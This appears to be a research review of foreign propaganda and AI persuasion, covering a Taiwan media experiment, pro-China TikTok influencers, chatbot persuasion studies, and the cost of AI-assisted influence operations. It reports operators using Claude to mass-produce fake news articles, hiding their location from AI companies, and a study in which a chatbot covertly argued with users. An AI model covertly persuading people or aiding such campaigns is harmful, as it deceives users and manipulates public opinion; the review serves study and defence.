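A field experiment in Taiwan came closer to ordinary news reading and also asked people how they had voted. *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) studied the China Times group, whose Taiwanese owner has large business interests in mainland China. Journalists have reported that the group receives subsidies and editorial instructions from Beijing. Kao calls this a covert strategy, but the articles in the experiment carried the China Times name, so readers could see the publisher even if they may not have known about Beijing's alleged role.

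Four weeks before the presidential election of January 2020, Kao surveyed 2,077 adults and excluded the 195 who already read the China Times. Half of the remaining 1,882, chosen at random, were given access to a website with the group's political news, updated daily and unaltered. A fifth were given a similar site with the group's entertainment news, and the rest received nothing. For the two weeks before the vote, people with access to either site got daily reminders and could earn about US$5 by averaging three minutes a day on it. About half of those offered the political site opened it, and they spent an average of 3.4 minutes a day there. The political site's coverage favoured Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing implicitly preferred, over the incumbent, Tsai Ing-wen.

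Kao surveyed the participants again the day after the election. Support for Han had risen by about 8 points among people offered no website, 9 points among those offered entertainment news, and 20 points among those offered political news. Compared with the other two groups combined, the offer of political news increased Han's support by 12.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.0 to 18.3). It also improved attitudes to China by about 0.2 standard deviations. People offered political news saw China as less of a threat and were keener on trade with it, but their trust in Xi Jinping's handling of world affairs did not change.

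The averages hide large differences between supporters of different parties, which the supplement to *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* reports in full.

| Participants | Effect on voting for Han | Effect on attitudes to China (1–5 index) |
|---|---|---|
| No party, or a party with no clear position on China | +19.2 points | +0.28 |
| Supporters of China-friendly parties | +16.0 points | +0.30 |
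| Supporters of China-sceptical parties | −0.1 points | −0.25 |

China-sceptical readers liked both Han and China less after reading. This is some evidence that participants were not just giving the answers they thought Kao wanted, because then all three groups should have moved in the same direction. The estimated effect on voting for Han was about 31 points among people who had paid no attention to the election, and close to zero among those who had followed it closely.

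Turnout rose among people offered the political news but did not change detectably among China-sceptics. Kao had not planned this test but ran it to check that the experiment had not discouraged anyone from voting. The rise complicates the 12-point estimate because only people who had voted were asked whom they voted for. Some of the effect may therefore come from more of Han's sympathisers voting, rather than from people changing which candidate they preferred.

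The other weakness is that fewer than half of the participants completed the final survey. Completion rates were similar across groups, but people's reasons for completing it may have differed between them. In Kao's data, nearly everyone who was offered the political site and answered the final survey had visited the site, which suggests that people with little interest in it had dropped out. The group with no website would not have lost people for that reason. When Kao assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, the estimated effect fell to about 5 points but remained statistically significant. An estimate of 5 to 12 points is therefore safer than 12 alone.

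Kao also estimates that the China Times website won Han about 244,000 votes, or 1.7 points of his 38.6 per cent share. This is probably much too high, because the calculation uses visits to the website in 2024 and 2025 and counts each relevant visit as a different person, although one reader can make dozens. It also assumes that following a single link has the same effect as reading the site for two weeks. Han lost by 18.5 points, so even the full 1.7 points would not have changed the result.

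Nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Kao had no money for a later survey and notes that earlier experiments suggest such effects are usually short-lived. A change in voting only has to last until polling day, so fading matters less for Han's support than for attitudes to China.

### Influencers on TikTok

Influencers who praise China often reach more people than its state media. Incerti and colleagues searched TikTok for videos tagged "#China" in February 2025, found about 23,000 accounts and classed 204 of them as pro-China influencers. About 10 per cent of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5 per cent of state media videos. It isn't clear that any government was behind the influencers. The researchers estimated that the median influencer eligible for TikTok's payments earned $400 to $800 a month from views, but they could not see payments from sponsors.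 Some of the accounts may belong to people who like China, or who have noticed that videos about it do well.

To measure the influencers' effect, the team built a working copy of TikTok and recruited 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Participants saw influencer videos, Chinese state media or unrelated videos. One in five had to watch whatever appeared. The rest could scroll past any video, and their feeds mixed the China videos with entertainment. The table gives the change relative to people who saw only unrelated videos.

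| Opinion of | Influencers, forced | Influencers, free choice | State media, forced | State media, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China overall (4-point scale) | +0.17 | +0.21 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Its economy (index) | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Its political system (index) | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Its culture (index) | +0.24 | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.03 |

All the influencer effects were statistically significant. A rise of 0.21 on a four-point scale is equivalent to about one person in five moving up one point. State media had only one significant effect in the main analysis, which was to lower overall opinion of China in the free-choice group. Neither kind of video affected whether people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings, the study's only measure of behaviour. Incerti and colleagues did not test whether the changes lasted.

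Forcing people to watch made less difference than the CGTN research might suggest. The influencers improved overall opinion of China about as much when people could skip the videos, though the effects on the other three measures were somewhat smaller. But the free-choice groups could only skip videos that the researchers had already put in their feed, and pro-China influencers appear fairly rarely on the real app.

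### Message and messenger

The influencer videos that raised opinion of China most included one claiming that the country has no homelessness, a guide to Chengdu and a film about a family electric car. The state media clips that lowered it most included Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow and officials attacking American tariffs, as well as a policeman trying to control some monkeys, which is harder to explain. The subject matter helps to explain why state media did so well in the 19-country experiment and so badly in this one. The 19-country videos were mostly about prosperity and competent government, and the United States was not one of the countries. The Americans in this experiment had also been told beforehand that they might see Chinese government content, which could have made them more suspicious of anything with a state broadcaster's name on it.

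Attacks on a country can still work on people from other countries. In experiments in Taiwan and south-eastern Europe, NSI's *IIJO CART Red Teaming Report* (2021) found that rival powers' propaganda against the United States lowered people's opinion of the country and their trust in it. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes a similar result in which Americans' approval of Ukraine fell by 10 per cent after they saw negative coverage of it in Russian media. These studies measured opinion of the target, whereas the TikTok study measured opinion of the sponsor, so an attack could succeed on one measure and fail on the other.

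It is less clear whether a sympathetic foreigner makes a better messenger. In *How Useful is a Useful Idiot*, McNamee and Liang ran two survey experiments with about 4,800 people in mainland China and the United States. Participants watched videos in which either an American or a Chinese speaker praised China's political model and described feeling free and safe there. Americans found the message more persuasive from a fellow American, while the speaker's nationality made no difference to the Chinese audience. A version of the study appeared in a journal in March 2026 as *Authoritarian Persuasion at Home and Abroad*.

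Incerti and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between Chinese influencers and American or European ones. But their influencers also covered different topics, so a more engaging topic could have offset any disadvantage of being Chinese. McNamee and Liang varied the speaker but kept the theme the same, so their study is the better test of whether nationality matters.

The influencers may also succeed because they are entertaining, but research inside China is mixed on whether entertainment persuades. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (Mattingly and Yao, 2022) found that nationalist television dramas and viral videos influenced Chinese viewers. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) tested entertaining government content on about 8,700 Chinese respondents and found no significant effect on their attitudes or political knowledge. The content seemed to put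 off people who would otherwise have chosen serious news.

### Why these effects are larger than those of covert accounts

One obvious difference between the studies is how much attention people gave the material. Visitors to Kao's political site spent about 48 minutes on it over the two weeks, while Russian posts were rare in most of the timelines that Eady and colleagues studied. In the TikTok study, each extra minute of influencer video raised opinion of China by about 0.1 points on the four-point scale.

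Similar amounts of attention can have opposite effects on opinion. When people could skip videos, they watched an average of 27 per cent of each state media clip and 28 per cent of each influencer video, but the two types of video had opposite effects on their opinion of China. In Taiwan, China-sceptical readers spent about as long on the site as China-friendly ones, but their opinions moved in the opposite direction.

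Whether people have made up their minds also seems to affect how well foreign persuasion works, and to matter more than the subject. A month before the Taiwanese election, 62 per cent of nonpartisans were undecided, compared with 17 per cent of China-sceptics, and the website moved votes only in the less settled groups. The IRA's heaviest audience had mostly settled on Trump already. Subject matter may still explain some of the difference. Most people outside China know little about how it is governed (43 per cent of the 19-country baseline group thought it had a democratic political system), whereas Americans in late 2016 had been hearing about Clinton and Trump for well over a year. But Kao found a large effect on a presidential vote, where persuasion is supposed to be especially difficult.

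Weak prior opinion is the best-supported explanation for who changes their mind, because the pattern appears within a single experiment where everyone was offered the same articles. This doesn't prove the explanation, because Kao could randomise the website but not people's politics, and the analysis by political interest was exploratory. The TikTok effects varied little by age, education or ideology, but none of these is a good measure of how much someone already knows about China.

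Research design probably explains much of the difference in effect size. The persuasion rate was about 45 per cent when people had to watch and answered immediately. In Taiwan, where people could ignore the site and Kao asked about votes, it was about 16 per cent, not adjusted for people who dropped out. The Twitter panels, which observed people who weren't paid to read anything, found no effect. The countries and messages also differed, so these results can't show how much of the difference is due to design, but they are consistent with artificial conditions inflating the effects.

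There is much less reason to think that being open about a foreign sponsor makes content persuasive. None of these experiments randomly varied whether viewers knew about a foreign sponsor. On TikTok, the openly state-run outlets did worse than influencers with no declared sponsor, although they also covered different subjects. A covert account that held the attention of undecided people for several minutes a day might therefore persuade them too.

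## How persuasive AI-written messages and AI conversations are

Operators can use AI to write short messages, write longer articles in the style of existing propaganda, or talk with people directly. Conversations have produced the largest effects in experiments, typically moving agreement with a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people researchers paid to discuss politics in their own country. Only the studies of propaganda articles used material from foreign campaigns.

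### Articles in the style of foreign propaganda

Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared real foreign propaganda with articles by GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write new ones making the same points. About 24 per cent of Americans who read nothing agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the prompts or removed the weakest articles, GPT-3's output could be as persuasive as the originals. GPT-3 is primitive by current standards, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what AI can do.

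Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed people articles from before and after the change, and both sets were persuasive. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports no significant difference in how persuasive the articles were or how credible readers found the site.

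AI therefore let the site grow without an obvious loss of quality, but there is no sign that it made individual articles more persuasive. The site's subjects changed along with its methods, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully isolate the effect of AI writing.

### Short messages and conversations

People's opinions of a message are a poor guide to its effect, because readers can rate a message more highly without changing their own attitudes, as Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Stronger studies measure readers' attitudes to the issue.

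*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI-written messages and AI conversations changed the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with one of 19 language models that argued for it. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models. The messages moved opinion by about 7 points, and conversations with the same models moved it by about 10.

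*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in the United States. The UK experiments were far larger and so better able to detect a gap of 3 points, which suggests that conversation probably persuades somewhat more. But a short message had about 70 per cent of a conversation's effect and takes much less of a reader's time.

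Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. Personalising the arguments added less than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would persuade most. When they used it to pick the replies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, that model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Operators can therefore run a persuasive model themselves, out of sight of American AI companies.

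Newer models also do better than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI and human persuaders argue for the same UK policies, without telling participants which they were talking to. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8 for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, 7 for professional canvassers and 5 for members of the public. An operation that replaced hired commenters with a chatbot might therefore write more persuasive messages as well as more of them, if people were willing to talk to it for as long as these participants did (a median of 14 minutes).

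### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Researchers at Yale have twice compared chatbots with real campaign advertising and got different results. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested 10,417 Americans for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and found the two about equally persuasive. In their first experiment, a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 points for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees charged to state residents. In the second, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues.

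By March 2026, chatbots were more persuasive than advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On tuition fees, the four models in their first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. They raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by an average of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because, owing to a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers had to reuse the advertisement's 2025 result of 9.7 points, which they adjusted to 5.9 to account for differences between the two samples.

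A second experiment, in November 2025, compared models and had no advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' improvement to more capable models, but the instructions and the amount of text the chatbots wrote also changed. In 2025 the team told the chatbots to listen, build rapport and show compassion, as door-to-door canvassers do. Half of the 2026 chatbots received something close to a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which was more persuasive than a canvassing style in the UK experiments. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much, with medians of 614 and 757 words per conversation in the two experiments, compared with 258 and 281 in 2025. Neither study tested old and new models side by side with the same instructions, so it is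 unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

A more recent result suggests that persuasiveness is growing slowly. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) found that conversations with a version of GPT-5.6 shifted UK adults' views by 12.6 points. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o had shifted views in the UK by 11.8 points more than a year earlier. The 2026 conversations were shorter, which may have reduced the newer model's effect, but they covered issues on which people had already proved fairly easy to persuade.

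### Votes, turnout and petitions

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election in their country. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Before and after the conversation, they said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for the named candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival.

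| Election | Chatbot argued for | Difference in stated votes for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | +3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | +2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | +8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | +9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | +9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | +6.3 points |

These figures compare the effects of two opposing chatbots, so they overstate what one campaign could achieve alone. During the conversation, stated votes rose by 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The small American effects fit the evidence from Taiwan that people with settled views are hard to persuade, although the three experiments differed in other ways.

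There is less evidence on turnout. Lin and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to vote, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States, a chatbot raised this stated likelihood by 2 to 3 points among supporters of the candidate it argued for, and did not detectably lower it among the other candidate's supporters. In Poland, it rose by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters but not among Nawrocki's, and in Canada neither chatbot had a significant overall effect. The study did not check voting records, so it can't show whether anyone actually voted.

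Researchers have measured some smaller political actions directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on causes such as nuclear disarmament. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The pro-China influencer videos on TikTok had no effect on whether people signed a petition, but the videos did not ask anyone to sign it.

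Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, a chatbot's effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures (the correlation was 0.05). Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Estimating votes from a shift in attitudes is therefore risky. It also means that a campaign could get sympathisers to act without changing anyone's mind.

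### Facts and accuracy

The number of factual claims in a conversation is one of the best predictors of how far it shifts attitudes. In the contest between AI and human debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

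Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change, and people who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied.

Techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 UK experiments, chatbots told to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than those simply told to persuade. But 62 per cent of claims by the best version of GPT-4o were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others. The most persuasive combinations of model and technique made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30 per cent) were inaccurate. The average was about 6 claims, of which about one (16 per cent) was inaccurate.

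False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and may not make AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated evidence, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims also had no additional association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

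The election experiments give some evidence that facts help chatbots persuade. When Lin and colleagues told the Canadian chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, stated votes for Poilievre rose by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. The same restriction made no significant difference to votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. The chatbots made some inaccurate claims, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries, according to the paper's abstract.

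Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive, however. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, this instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3, but lowered that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Both findings could be true if people respond more to the number of arguments than to citations and statistics, but no experiment has varied the number of claims alone. Facts also seem to matter less for getting people to act. Of the eight styles in the second petition experiment, the one based on facts about the issue gained the fewest signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points.

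### How long the effects last

Follow-up surveys agree that much of the effect fades within weeks.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 (US immigration policy) | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (UK policies) | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (elections) | Over a month | About a third |
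| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (UK policies) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the longest follow-up, an initial shift of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

An effect that lasts for months is evidence that at least some participants changed their minds, rather than giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In an election campaign, though, conversations in the final weeks would matter far more than conversations the previous spring. Operators could also return to the same people, but none of these follow-ups tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

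### People who can scroll past

Nearly all these experiments ensured that participants saw the AI's messages, whereas a real campaign would have to get people's attention first. Some evidence suggests that people find such conversations interesting. Participants in the 2025 UK experiments could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic pay, but on average they continued for seven. However, they had already signed up for a paid survey, and they had no feed of other posts competing for their attention.

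In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people outside a survey panel with an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, wrote at least two messages. In the survey experiment on tuition fees, support shifted by about 5 points after a month. If the same applied to these 73 people, the chatbot would have changed the minds of about four of them. That estimate may be too high, because people recruited through the advertisement engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants did.

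Conventional advertising loses much of its effect outside surveys too. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of its effect in a survey experiment an advertisement would keep if it ran on YouTube and viewers could not skip it. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the range was 1 to 60, so this is a rough professional guess.

The best direct evidence comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of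 them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval 0 to 0.07), while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 point and 21 points, respectively, in a vote on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

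Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap. The subject never came up for 40 per cent of the people with the modified chatbot, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. If the chatbot had no effect on them, its average effect on everyone else was about 0.057 standard deviations, still a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Most of the gap must therefore come from weak exposure. The chatbot made passing remarks in an average of two or three conversations per person, and some of the remarks' effect may have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

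An operator with fake social media accounts can raise any subject, but strangers can ignore it. A company that controls a popular chatbot faces a different problem, but it also needs people's attention. This need for attention is one reason Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect it to be hard to use AI to change public opinion durably on a large scale.

### Applying the results to foreign campaigns

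The studies by Goldstein and Wack tested text from foreign operations, or imitations of it, on survey participants. None of the conversation experiments involved a foreign sponsor. British participants discussed British policies, and voters in the election experiments discussed their own countries' candidates. Predicting a foreign chatbot's effect from these experiments requires extrapolation.

Covert campaigns have one advantage over overt ones, because people who don't know that a chatbot has a foreign sponsor can't hold that against its argument. Whether people know they are talking to an AI may not matter much. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were equally persuasive whether they said they were human or AI. Knowing the chatbot's purpose may matter more, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing its aim and instructions cut its effect by about half. But they described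 the sponsor only as a campaign promoting the policy, and learning that a foreign government was behind it could reduce the effect further.

The experiments could also understate how persuasive a foreign operator can be in a few conversations. Participants were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective between people who already know each other. In the MEK operation, an AI agent imitated an activist in conversations with his own contacts. These conversations may have been more persuasive than a chat with a stranger, but the agent could hold them only with people who already knew the activist.

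## What AI does to the cost of a campaign

An influence operation has to pay for writing and translation, images and video, accounts and hosting, distribution, and management. AI has made writing extremely cheap and reduced the cost of images and office work, but it has done much less to reduce the cost of getting people to see the content.

| Cost | What the money buys | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
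| Writing and translation | Posts, articles, comments, versions in other languages | Falls by more than half, and almost to zero if nobody checks the output |
| Images and video | Profile photos, graphics, short videos | Falls, but by an unknown amount |
| Accounts and hosting | Websites, phone numbers, internet addresses, software | Software gets cheaper, the rest changes little |
| Distribution | Advertising, airtime, building a following | Little direct change |
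| Management | Planning, hiring, supervision, reports to clients | Falls, because a model can do much of the paperwork |

### Where the savings are

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses press reports about Russian troll farms to estimate what a post costs to write by hand. Staff earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote roughly 5 to 25 posts or comments an hour, which gives an average of about 44 cents a post. A language model could generate the same post for 0.06 to 2.4 cents at 2023 prices.

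Most operators would still want someone to check the output, so Musser's main estimate includes a reviewer:

**cost per usable post = (cost of reviewing one output + cost of generating it) ÷ share of outputs that are usable**

If a person can review posts 2 to 10 times as fast as they can write them, AI starts to save money once about a quarter of its outputs are usable. With a highly reliable model, the saving reaches about 70 per cent. A model with three-quarters of its outputs usable could save more than $3 million over 10 million tweets. That volume is realistic for a government. Musser estimates that campaigns linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted at least 15 million tweets by the end of 2021.

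Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wages. An operator who stops checking posts cuts the cost of each from 44 cents to about 1 cent. In 2023 Musser expected few operators to do this, except in campaigns meant only to distract people, where quality hardly matters.

Refusals by AI models add little to the cost of a campaign, because an operator can switch to a model that complies. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would write posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The most resistant model repeated or strengthened the claim in 9 per cent of its responses, and the least resistant in 91 per cent. The smallest model from the French developer Mistral, with 3 billion parameters, did so more than 87 per cent of the time, and a model of that size is cheap to run.

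But writing is only part of a campaign's budget. The Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million in 2014, according to press reports that Musser cites, and about half of it probably went on salaries for some 600 staff. If all of them had only written content, a 70 per cent saving on salaries would have cut the total budget by 35 per cent. The real saving would have been smaller, because staff had other work to do. Musser notes that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

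There is less evidence on images and video. Schneier on Security's *Political Disinformation and AI* argues that AI makes short, provocative videos much easier to produce. Quelle and colleagues describe how Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video during the 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel. Neither source gives a cost. Musser suggests the same formula could apply to images, with a designer touching up the images where a reviewer would lightly edit text.

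AI mainly reduces the programming cost of accounts and hosting. The Turkish firm that targeted Malaysia used Claude to build software for running its fake accounts, but such software still needs a supply of internet addresses to make the accounts look separate. Operators also have to hide from the AI companies. Anthropic found operators using foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and third-party services to disguise their locations.

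A language model could write scripts and help manage staff for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, but the operation still needed broadcasters to reach listeners. Its operator in the capital, Bangui, had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also helped score staff articles and recommended which employees to keep or dismiss. Anthropic thinks such work would otherwise need a staffed office. To reach listeners, the operation relied on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded in 2017. It also offered places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime on the national broadcaster.

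Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an influence organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that investigators obtained invoices for both products linked to Artur Tevosyan, another key figure in Politology. The organisation was therefore buying the same commercial AI products as other customers.

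### How the French network worked

LKM Company, the French advertising agency, built most of its network in the summer of 2025. It registered domains for about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks and ran them all on shared infrastructure. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts posted comments to make the articles look popular. Many of these accounts had AI-generated profile photos.

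Each article began with a prompt telling Claude either to write an original article or to rewrite one by a real journalist. Every prompt asked for JSON, a format that software can read automatically, with the text already laid out as a web page. The prompts set exact character limits and required three or four links to other pages on the same site, meant to improve the site's ranking in search engines. Because every article arrived in the same form, LKM's software could publish it without anyone copying text or arranging a page. The articles appeared under the names of invented journalists, and the X accounts then spread the links.

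LKM also used this system to rewrite the same story with opposite political angles for different audiences. The operator could give Claude a real article with the country and political angle of one site, then submit it again with the opposite angle for another. In an invented example, a report on a new mining agreement could become a story about jobs and investment on one site and about foreigners taking the country's minerals on another. In other cases LKM added a political angle to a story that had none, or moved a story to an unrelated region without its original context.

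The sites used this method in a coordinated release on 11 September 2025, when they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. They adjusted the tone of each article for its regional audience, but not its political side. Many X accounts spread the links at the same time.

A traditional newsroom would have to pay for each version separately, whereas LKM needed only another prompt. This particularly helps a firm for hire, which can serve clients with opposing aims using the same websites and software. Anthropic only infers that LKM changed sides according to who was paying. The clearest sign of a client's interest was 318 articles about Congo, which mostly supported its government and made up less than 4 per cent of the network's output. Much of the rest may have been meant to make the sites look like real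 news outlets or to attract search traffic.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At the 2023 price that Musser gives for OpenAI's largest model, generating an article of about 750 words would cost 6 cents, so generating all of them would have cost roughly $535, excluding the cost of processing the source articles. If Russian troll-farm staff had written one article an hour, their wages would have come to between $13,000 and $85,000. Writers in France, or a staff covering all the languages, would presumably have cost far more.

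Anthropic found little observable engagement from real people with most of this content, despite the thousands of articles and hundreds of supporting accounts. The early shutdown may be part of the reason, but the sites were publishing by September 2025 and Anthropic closed the account in December at the earliest, so they had three months or more to attract readers.

### The price of changing a mind

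For a sponsor who wants to change opinions, the relevant cost is the price of each person persuaded:

**cost per persuaded person = cost per person exposed ÷ net share persuaded**

The net share is the percentage who move towards the sponsor's position minus the percentage who move away from it. Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach to compare chatbots with advertising in the United States. They estimated that AI persuasion cost $48 to $74 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports almost the same range, $48 to $75, from the study's later journal version.

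| Method | Cost per person exposed | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, with people recruited through the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, with a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with a Meta advertisement offering no payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

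Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. The rest of the money went on finding people and, in two of the three methods, paying them to take part. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen by about $1.

The comparison with advertising depends heavily on two assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1 per cent of its 5-point survey effect in real life, which was the lowest guess from the experts they consulted. They also assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its own effect. With the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, far less than a chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

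Chen and colleagues chose a low figure because field studies of campaigning usually find tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Someone typing replies to a chatbot is also probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. But this hardly justifies assuming that a chatbot keeps a hundred times as much of its effect as an advertisement does.

The price of exposure is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues used $50 per thousand advertisement views, based on what campaign professionals said they had paid during the 2024 election. At Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10, advertising would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter, even if the advertisement kept only 1 per cent of its effect. The $53 estimate for the chatbot counts everyone who wrote at least one message. Counting only people who wrote two or more raises it to about $73.

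Conversations might cost foreign operators even more, because a university ran the Meta advertisements and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors. Hedrih points out that participants knew they were taking part in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem more neutral. The estimate is useful for showing where the money goes but is weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

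### What stronger models would change

The newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 had an immediate effect of about 20 points on views on tuition fees, up from 13. If the effect faded at the same rate as before, about 8 points would remain after a month. If the cost of exposure also stayed the same, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48–$74 to about $31–$47. The estimate for advertising would stay near $100, because advertisements were about as persuasive as before.

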